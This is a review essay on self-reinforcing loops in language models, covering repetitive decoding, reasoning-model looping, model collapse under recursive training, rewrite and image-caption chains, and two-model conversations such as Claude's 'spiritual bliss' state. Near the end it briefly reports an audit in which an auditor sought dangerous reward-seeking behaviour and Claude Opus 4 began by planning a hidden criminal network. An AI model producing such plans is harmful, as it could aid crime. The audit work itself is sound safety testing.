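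Plain sampling chooses unlikely words too often. Each is rarely chosen, but a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. An unsuitable word then becomes part of the context for everything after it. In one passage about stranded whales, GPT-2's output included a made-up creature called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, to exclude these unlikely words. It keeps few words when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out, whereas top-k always keeps the same number. At *p* = 0.95, its output came close to human text in both repetition and perplexity. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for its success. They proved that discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero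 probability in the true distribution the model approximates.

Training can weaken the feedback directly. Xu and colleagues created examples of repeated sentences and trained their model to make each repetition half as probable as the last. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with about 0.01% in human text. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that its tendency to repeat had not been necessary for good prediction. Research on the internal workings of models, reviewed in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points to induction heads, components that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Neurons in later layers then amplify the copying.

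### Looping in current models

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. It became milder for a while, as models grew and their tuning data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

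Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature, and looping largely disappeared at higher settings. Most developers recommend a fairly high temperature for this reason. Larger models looped less. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its low-temperature answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Looping was also more common on hard problems. At temperature 0, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. Several models tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning looped little. None of the reasoning models had more than 32 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

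OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on answers written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. Imitation alone can't explain that difference, and Pipis and colleagues attribute it to errors in learning.

They illustrate one such error with a simple calculation. Suppose at some point in a problem, the training examples step towards the answer 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn. If the model cannot tell which of five steps is right, the best it can do is split the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Going back is then the most likely single choice, so at temperature 0 the model always goes back. A small network they trained on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers did much the same, bouncing between the start and the first junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of cases, compared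 with 20% for guessing.

Raising the temperature breaks such loops without correcting the error. In a version of the puzzle whose examples also explored wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Better examples can help more than a higher temperature. In another version, the network kept returning to the same wrong paths, and greedy decoding found the goal only 44% of the time. When the examples favoured paths not yet tried, the network found the goal every time and never revisited a path.

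Ordinary sampling does not always prevent loops in longer exchanges. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and the older Llama 2 13B, at temperature 0.7 with *p* = 0.95. Each model read only the other's latest output and took 25 turns. Of 50 seeds, 35 led to repetition. One conversation began with railway stations at night and ended in a list of local shops and offices the speaker liked to visit.

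The interaction may not be the cause, because even a small risk of looping adds up over a long text. GPT-2 looped in about 9% of 200-token passages at temperature 0.7 with top-k sampling. If every further 200 tokens carried the same risk and no loop ever broke, about 69% of texts would be looping after 2,500 tokens, the maximum length of these conversations. That is close to the 35 out of 50 conversations that got stuck, but the match is partly luck, since the models and cut-off rules differ. Every run used both models, so the experiment cannot show whether either one would have got stuck just as often by continuing its own text.

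## Training models on their own output, 2023–2026

The two models in Maiti and colleagues' experiment kept the same weights throughout. Researchers have studied a different loop in much more detail, in which developers train a new model on text or images generated by an earlier one, then use the new model's output to train the next. Because the weights change each round, a gap in one model's output can become permanent in its successors' output. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues called this a self-consuming loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call the resulting damage model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), having first described it in a 2023 preprint.

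### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. A model learns from a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may miss the best fit. The finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose the model is only a list of word frequencies. A program generates a corpus by drawing words at random according to the list, counts them to make a new list, and repeats the process, with every corpus the same large size. A word that occurs once in the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next corpus. If it doesn't appear, its frequency on the new list is zero, and no later corpus can contain it.

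| Occurrences in the original | Chance of loss within 1 round | Within 10 rounds | Within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 14% |

A word ten times as common lasts about ten times as long, which agrees with the general result in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024).

Averaged over many runs, the procedure doesn't favour common words, and a word that makes up 1% of one corpus makes up 1% of the next. But in each run, a word that disappears can't return, so words drop out until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original text. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

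### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The same thing happens with numbers. Take a bell curve, draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is then the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because the numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, this underestimates the variance on average. For a sample of *n* numbers,

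$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{t+1}\mid\sigma^2_t\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t,$$

so with *n* = 100 the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left.

Statisticians usually correct the underestimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues and Alemohammad and colleagues both proved that, even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original. After 100 rounds, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance with the correction and about 13% without it. A few runs with unusually high variance keep the average constant in the corrected version.

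Larger samples slow model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* estimates that if each round draws *n* numbers, their spread vanishes after roughly *n* rounds, so a loop that drew a million numbers each round would take about a million rounds.

### Experiments with images and text

Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of models to generate faces, each from scratch and entirely on its predecessors' pictures. A cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with every generation, and quality and variety fell within five generations. Another series generated handwritten digits, which were illegible by the tenth generation. When the researchers sampled in favour of typical images, much as a low temperature favours likely words, the digits stayed legible but converged towards a single version of each numeral. Adding enough fresh real data in every generation prevented the decline.

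For text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Tuning it on a collection of Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The tuned model then wrote the next 64 tokens for every 64-token block in the collection, and the researchers tuned the next model on these continuations. They ran the whole series five times. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

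The measured damage was milder than this example suggests. For training without any original text, the paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose to 28 or that it rose by up to 28 points. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the curves in the preprint and found that perplexity rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The loss was minor when Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original text each round.

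The models generated text with beam search, which may explain part of the decline because it makes GPT-2 repeat itself even without training on its own output. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the later models did even worse, so verbatim loops are not the whole explanation. A larger share of the later models' output was also text to which the first model assigned a high probability, alongside a growing tail of text that the first model would never have produced.

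### Adding data instead of replacing it

In the harshest versions of these experiments, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that new text on the web instead accumulates alongside the old. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. The table shows the prediction error of the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 9 million weights. The error is the logarithm of perplexity, so 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 and 9.85 to about 19,000.

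| Temperature when generating | 1st model | 4th model, replacing | 10th model, replacing | 4th model, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 | 1.75 |

Accumulation slightly lowered the error, though later models also trained for longer because they had more data. The amount of data was not the main reason for the difference. When the researchers replaced the stories with a larger, entirely synthetic collection to match the accumulated total, the fourth model's error still rose to 2.18. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data here came from language models.)

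A few rounds cannot show that error will stay bounded for ever, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied linear regression, where they could prove it. Somebody fits a linear formula with *d* coefficients to *T* noisy data points, uses the formula to generate *T* new values with fresh noise of variance σ², and fits again. If new data replace old, the expected error after *n* rounds is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

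If the data accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

After 100 rounds, replacement multiplies the first model's error by 100, while accumulation multiplies it by about 1.63. Accumulation adds less error because the batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data at that point, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error, and these additions have a finite sum. Replacing the data with an ever larger synthetic set multiplies the original error by about 5.2 after 100 rounds, and this figure keeps growing slowly.

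A model's output can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of celebrities, and there accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it. After several rounds, the generated faces rarely had glasses or accessories. The model could still accurately reconstruct glasses and hats from photographs that contained them, so it could still represent these details but tended to generate a narrower range of faces.

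### What counts as collapse

Alemohammad and colleagues had already tried accumulation with face images, and concluded that keeping the original data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the graph of those results and concluded that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Both descriptions fit the graph, because Alemohammad's group counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group counted only unlimited growth.

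Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the accumulation experiments, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They include rising error, vanishing variance, loss of rare cases, blurring of distinct categories, and the appearance of material unlike anything in the original data. Even a single paper can switch between definitions. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in the bell-curve loop the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that all of this growth comes from the curve's centre, which moves a little at random in every round, and not from the lost variance.

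*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single run instead of the average over many, because developers of large models can afford only one. The corrected bell curve supports this choice because its average variance never changes, even though nearly every run loses its variety.

Differing definitions of collapse also explain how alarming and reassuring results can both be right. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. Such a model's error stops falling but remains bounded. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse generally irreversible and say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, but they also report that accumulating real data can mitigate it. These warnings are hard to interpret without knowing which kind of collapse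 each cited study measured.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic failure unlikely for commercial models. They calculate that in the word-frequency loop, a developer using all public text could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But words that occur once start to disappear in the first round, long before total collapse. They expect models to lose some rare material in practice, but say it is unclear how much or how fast.

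Developers can also change which data they use or how a model learns from them. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), selecting synthetic data with a verifier has prevented the decline. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a training method that gives less weight to words a model already predicts confidently. Models trained this way reportedly tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before showing signs of collapse.

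### Loops that drift towards randomness

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied a broad class of simple statistical models retrained on their own output. The models collapse when they are fitted by maximum likelihood without outside data. Adding one outside data point in each round can prevent this, even when there are so many self-generated points that one more would ordinarily make no difference. The self-generated data shift the model randomly each round, while the outside points keep pulling it towards the same place.

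A prior can also prevent collapse in some of these models. If the distribution of the model's parameters then stabilises, it is proportional to the square of the prior, whereas Griffiths and Kalish's samplers converged to the prior itself. Squaring the prior strengthens its preferences, much as the maximisers did by choosing the most probable language. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from the models they analysed.

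They also cite work by Marchi and colleagues in which closed-loop learning had the opposite outcome and the models ended up producing random output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, worked out one way this can happen. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Programs stop slightly early because the calculation becomes unstable near the end, so a trace of noise remains. Suppose each round's training data consist of a share α of fresh real data, with the rest coming from the previous model. Even if training is otherwise perfect, the output converges to

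$$p_\infty = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,p_{k+1},$$

where $p_{k+1}$ is the real data after *k* + 1 doses of noise. If half the data are fresh, only about 0.1% of the eventual output has had more than ten doses. If a tenth are fresh, the figure is 35%. Fine structure disappears first, and as α approaches zero the output approaches pure noise. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the accumulation stops if developers let the process run closer to the end in each successive round. Language models that choose one word after another have no such stopping step, so this particular mechanism does not apply to them.

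*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of simple networks trained on generated data can also settle on a stable, structured dataset. The outcome therefore depends on the learners' biases and the errors they introduce, as well as on whether the training loop is closed to outside data.

### Why the results do not carry over to conversation

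All of these losses and drifts occur because somebody fits a new model to generated data. A word that vanishes from the frequency list is gone for good, but two models in conversation are not refitted, so a word that neither has used for a thousand turns can still be as probable as before in a suitable context. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output, and adds that the theory allows diversity between sentences to increase. Model collapse is therefore not evidence that conversation narrows output, and the semantic collapse that Kong and colleagues report with fixed weights needs a different explanation.

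The bell curve shrinks because each round draws only 100 numbers, and it would shrink just as fast if the first curve were perfect. Model collapse therefore does not show that a finite stock of human writing makes a closed loop degenerate.

The effect of temperature is more relevant to conversation. When new data replaced old, generating stories at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0 more than tripled the tenth GPT-2 model's error. A low temperature also makes unlikely words rarer in conversation, but the operator can undo this by raising the temperature, whereas retraining makes the change part of the next model's weights.

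The two loops could combine if developers trained later models on conversations between earlier ones. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's data.

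## Passing a text or picture from model to model, 2024–2026

Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and let only the text change. In a transmission chain, each participant rewrites a text and passes only the new version to the next. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used this design in 1932 to study how stories and drawings change as people reproduce them from memory. With language models, each participant is a fresh copy of the model that receives the same instruction and the latest version of the text.

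The data processing inequality applies fully to such a chain, so rewriting cannot add information about the original text. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly a chain loses that information and what text it ends with.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 rewrites each, using six models and 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. In the last case, the model passed on only its continuation, so the original words were gone after one step. Programs then scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

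One opening text was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to a man who had called him a liar and mocked his war service. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the writer was still breaking off the friendship, but more politely. The chain of texts inspired by the message ended with advice on forming authentic connections. The chain of continuations ended with a farewell to a dead friend whose "laughter and light" would be a beacon of hope.

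### Estimating where a chain settles

Suppose that each rewrite multiplies a text's positivity score by 0.5 and adds 0.3. A chain that starts at 0 goes to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and one that starts at 1 goes to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. Both approach 0.6, the only score that the rule leaves unchanged, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. In general, if the rule is to multiply by *s* and add *I*, the score after *k* steps is

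$$x_k = \frac{I}{1-s} + s^k\left(x_0-\frac{I}{1-s}\right).$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as steps are repeated if *s* lies between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call *I*/(1 − *s*) the position of the attractor and 1 − *s* its strength. They estimated *I* and *s* by fitting a straight line to the scores of the opening texts and the scores 50 rewrites later, so one "step" in their calculation is a whole chain. A strength of 0.5 means half of the initial difference between two texts is left after 50 rewrites. If every rewrite removed the same share of the remaining difference, that share would be only about 1.4%.

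Every combination of property, task and model had an attractor in this sense. This is a fairly weak criterion, because a chain meets it whenever differences between the openings shrink on average. Strength measures how little the final scores depend on the opening scores, not how similar the final texts are, so it would be 1 even if the final scores were scattered at random with no relation to the opening scores. Toxicity scores converged to a narrow peak near zero. But the positivity scores of the two Llama 3 models ended up in two separate peaks, and fitting a straight line can place the "attractor" between them, where few texts finish.

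Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the difference between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with the freedom allowed, for every property except length.

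Perhaps surprisingly, raising the temperature strengthened attraction in the two more constrained tasks. Random changes can keep a loop varied, but they also help make later outputs less dependent on the chain's starting point. Chains that alternated between two models often, but not always, settled between the positions reached by chains using each model alone.

The first rewrite can be a poor guide to later ones. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine generations Llama's was much less toxic. Mistral also degenerated in a more familiar way when it continued a text about making Chinese chess accessible to disabled players. The number of hashtags jumped from 12 in one version to 283 in the next, and by generation 45 the text was nothing but hashtags with short explanations. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags from their main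 analysis, so the attractors they report do not include this failure.

### Paraphrases that alternate

A long sentence has a vast number of acceptable paraphrases, so paraphrasing ought to be a good test of variety in wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The chains tended to alternate between two wordings. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, its seventh and ninth versions both began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard", while the eighth began "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

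To measure the cycle, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two rounds earlier. They counted the small edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled this edit distance to between 0 and 1, averaged it over the run, and subtracted the average from 1. The result, which they call τ, is 1 for a perfect two-step cycle. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for the smallest Qwen model. For comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 in a related test, which would correspond to a τ of 0.32.

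The two-step cycle arises because a paraphrase has to differ from its input but not from the version before that. That earlier version is already a valid paraphrase, and the model itself produced it, so the model is likely to produce something close to it again. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the earlier version and required the new one to differ from both, the chains settled into cycles of three. In each case the cycle was the shortest that the instruction allowed. They found similar two-step cycles when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth. In all these tasks, the model can easily recover the previous text.

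Switching randomly among four prompts or alternating among four models did not remove the cycle. Other changes weakened it, including giving GPT-4o-mini an elaborate prompt and editing 5% of the text after each round (see table).

| Change to the loop | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt demanding varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
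| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Part of the effect arises because Wang and colleagues had the model produce ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one. This makes the chain more like the maximisers in iterated learning, who always choose the most likely language, than like the samplers. This selection method may also explain why raising the temperature failed to break the cycle before the text became nonsense. When they passed on a randomly chosen candidate instead, which they recommend, the cycle weakened with little loss of meaning.

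The wording in these chains becomes less varied. We can't learn from them whether models run out of things to say, because the models were instructed to keep saying the same thing.

### Picture and caption loops

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, built a chain from two kinds of model. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next text. They chose 100 opening texts to be as different from one another as possible and ran each at seven temperatures for 100 steps, giving 700 chains. (The temperature applied only to the captions, because the image generator uses random noise at every setting.)

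One chain began with a description of a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what looked like a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music", which in other chains included stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and pastoral villages.

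Temperature had little effect on the motifs in the final captions. Successive captions differed by a cosine distance of about 0.22 at the highest settings and 0.13 at the lowest, but the final captions were about equally far from the opening text, at 0.87 and 0.85. The researchers grouped the final captions by their embeddings and found roughly 15 to 20 groups at each temperature, but only 12 when they pooled all 700 captions. If each temperature had led to its own motifs, the pooled captions should have formed more groups than those from a single temperature.

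The sorting method divides any collection into groups, and the researchers chose 12 because extra groups added little, so the number is not a count of distinct pictures. One group covers sports and action, and another covers domestic scenes and food. The chains clearly moved towards stock imagery, but these categories are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that all the chains reached "nearly identical visuals".

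Hintze and colleagues then tried all 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, with 40 chains for each. The chains still converged on generic pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from step to step and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%, leaving most of the variation unexplained by either.

Whether these motifs are strictly attractors depends on how long a loop stays in one. In some runs of 1,000 steps, the picture from step 100 seemed to keep coming back, though the researchers did not analyse those runs systematically. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the loops sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred steps later. In the same piece, Hintze said that the motifs are very stable but that over a thousand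 images the loops "rear off". A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether a loop leaves a motif rarely or never.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also reports rapid convergence in an image and caption loop, based on the similarity between consecutive images, which was generally above 0.75 from the second round on. This is weaker evidence, since small changes in each round can still add up to a large one.

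Hintze and colleagues did not train any models in their experiment, although Fortune (2026) presented the result as a partial answer to what happens when AI starts training on its own output.

### How much the instruction decides

All the loops described so far repeat a task that allows the content to settle. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran the same small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in two loops with different instructions. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning, and the other was to summarise it and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

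| | Rewriting | Summarising and negating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the opening sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters found in 50 steps | yes | none |

Tacheny concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls whether a loop contracts or explores. The instruction clearly matters, but the experiment can't show that the model doesn't, because it used only one model and one opening sentence. The evidence for exploration is also weak. The method required successive sentences in a cluster to have a similarity of at least 0.8, apart from brief interruptions. A loop that alternated forever between a statement and its opposite would never meet this condition, so the method would classify that cycle as exploration.

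Tacheny found that rephrasing chains contract, while Perez and colleagues found the weakest attraction in rephrasing. These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Tacheny tested whether one run settles down, and a rephrasing chain does so quickly because it has little room to move. Perez and colleagues tested whether chains with different openings end up alike, and rephrasing chains mostly don't, because each settles close to its own opening. A loop can therefore be very repetitive without pulling anything towards a common region. An experiment needs many openings as well as long runs to show that models share an attractor in the sense used here.

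### Pushing a loop off course

If a loop has settled, a small disturbance should not move it for long. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) inserted text into 30-step loops, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and compared them with twin runs without the insertion. He grouped the late stages of the runs by their embeddings and checked whether each disturbed run finished in the same group as its twin.

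He also varied what the model could read at each step. In append mode, each output is added to the transcript. In replace mode, the latest output overwrites everything before it, as in a transmission chain. In dialogue mode, the transcript consists of turns by different speakers.

Even without any insertion, two append runs with the same opening ended in different groups about 35% of the time. Random word choice alone separated them, so these loops could settle into more than one group. Inserting about 40 tokens (roughly two sentences) written to fit the transcript raised the rate to 50%, and it levelled off near 67%, at most 32 percentage points above the rate without insertion. In the dialogue loop, inserting as few as five tokens of neutral text led to a different ending in 62% of runs, though the 35% from append mode is not a fair baseline for that loop.

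Disturbances were more likely to last when the model could read the full transcript. When it could read only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved the loop out of its original group in about 36% of runs, and the loop stayed out until the end. The inserted text had usually dropped out of view within 10 to 15 steps. With the full transcript in view, the figure reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75% to 80% at 1,500.

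In replace mode, nearly every insertion changed the outcome, because the inserted text overwrote the only text the loop carried forward. When Kaplanski instead let the model read the insertion once and kept the model's own output as the next state, only 12% to 32% of runs switched. How easily transmission chains change course, and how quickly they lose earlier content, therefore depends partly on software that discards everything except the latest version.

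### Memorised samples that stay put

Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly fed a model its own output to find out whether a given text or picture had been in its training data. Samples from the training data, which they call anchored, changed slowly, while unseen samples drifted away from where they began.

The most controlled test used small image models trained on between 100 and 10,000 pictures. A little noise was added to a picture, the model removed it, and this was repeated 40 times. Pictures the model had not been trained on moved 1.5 to 2 times as far as training pictures. More than 90% of the unseen pictures finished closer to the training pictures than they had started, whatever the size of the training set.

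The researchers also covered part of a picture before starting the loop, then checked whether the final image was closer to the full original than to any of ten other pictures of the same kind. With a larger model and 60% of the picture covered, it was for 31% of the pictures the model had trained on and 7% of unseen ones. Chance would give about 9%, so the final images showed no sign of which unseen picture they came from.

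For language models, each step consisted of continuing the text and dropping its oldest part, so after a few steps none of the original was left. Here too, the output changed more slowly if the model had been trained on the original text.

Of these experiments, this is the most direct evidence that training data influence where a loop goes. Each memorised sample is a separate place where a loop can settle, so the result does not suggest that all loops end up in the same place. How closely a loop stays to a sample also depends on how much the model rewrites at each step. If the loop replaces most of a picture, even a training sample loses its details, and a caption loop replaces the entire picture every time.

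### Information lost at each step

Bartlett thought stories changed in human chains because people simplified them, exaggerated particular details, and made them fit what they already knew. In later experiments reviewed by Hintze and colleagues, people passing on a mathematical relationship tended to end up with a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw. Convergence in a transmission chain is therefore not unique to machines or their training data.

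Loss of information accounts for much of what happens in the picture loops. A picture of a politician with a newspaper cannot show that he is trying to sell a peace deal, so the caption leaves this out and the image generator works without it. The generator also has to invent whatever the caption doesn't specify. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes this in a loop that began with the prompt "a happy day", where the generator kept adding details compatible with the text. Loops that began with a picture stayed much closer to their starting point, over as many as 20 rounds.

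Where a chain ends up also depends on what the model puts in place of the lost details, which varies between models. In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B settled at a lower positivity than most of the other models, although all of them received the same openings and instructions. Hintze attributes the stock imagery to the training pictures, whose common denominator, he told Scimex, "is what we take pictures of". His explanation is plausible and fits the drift towards training pictures that Łapacz and Pawlak measured, but his experiment did not vary the training data.

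The paraphrase cycles need a different explanation, because they lose very little information. Wang and colleagues found that, over the rounds, predicting the previous version from the next became almost as easy as predicting the next from the previous, yet the text still alternated between two wordings. Two models in conversation can usually read everything they have said so far, so they lose much less at each turn than a caption loop does. If their conversations still become less varied, forgetting is unlikely to be the main reason.

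## Two models talking without a task, 2024–2026

In 2024 the artist and programmer Andy Ayrey connected two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and let them write to each other. He published the transcripts on the website Infinite Backrooms. Many drift into invented religions, prophecies and pictures made of keyboard characters. The transcripts are weak evidence of what models do by default, because Ayrey encouraged strange output by telling the models to pretend they were at a computer terminal and that meaning was optional.

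### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic later ran a simpler test in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other. The copies received only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom." Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes how the company tested the models, reports word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

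In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They were always warm and enthusiastic. They went on to thank each other profusely, and their language became poetic or spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or blank space to represent silence. The copies borrowed a good deal from Buddhism but rarely mentioned supernatural beings. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

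| Word or symbol | Conversations containing it | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| love | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| spiral emoji | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The words were common in nearly every conversation, but the average of 15.0 spiral emojis per conversation is misleading. One conversation contains 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses across all 200 conversations.

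These 200 conversations all began in much the same way, so they can't show that conversations with many different starting points reach this state. Anthropic's automated audits are better evidence of that. The model had a specific task or role in them, sometimes a harmful one, and still reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. Anthropic had seen no other state like it. In one audit, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour, and Opus 4 began with plans for a hidden criminal network and finished with short lines about a gateless gate and a title of the Buddha.

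Something similar happened in Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude models run a small shop in its office. In a later phase, the shopkeeping agent reported to another agent acting as chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted through the night and ended up discussing eternal transcendence. These agents had a task, but presumably little to do while the office was empty.

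When the two copies of Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They discussed consciousness and thanked each other as before, but usually stopped without any spiritual language, emoji or silence. So roughly three-quarters of each 30-turn transcript comes after the point at which the models would typically have stopped. Much of the "bliss" may be what Opus 4 writes when it has said goodbye but is required to send another message.

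That also makes it hard to read the state as something the model wants. Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, and it replied that such conversations, if it had any experience at all, seemed joyous and ought to continue. Yet when it had the choice, it left before the joyous part. (Anthropic itself doubts that a model's reports about itself are a good guide to its welfare.)

### The same test on later Claude models

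Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the test on several generations of Claude, again with 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The opening prompts were different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

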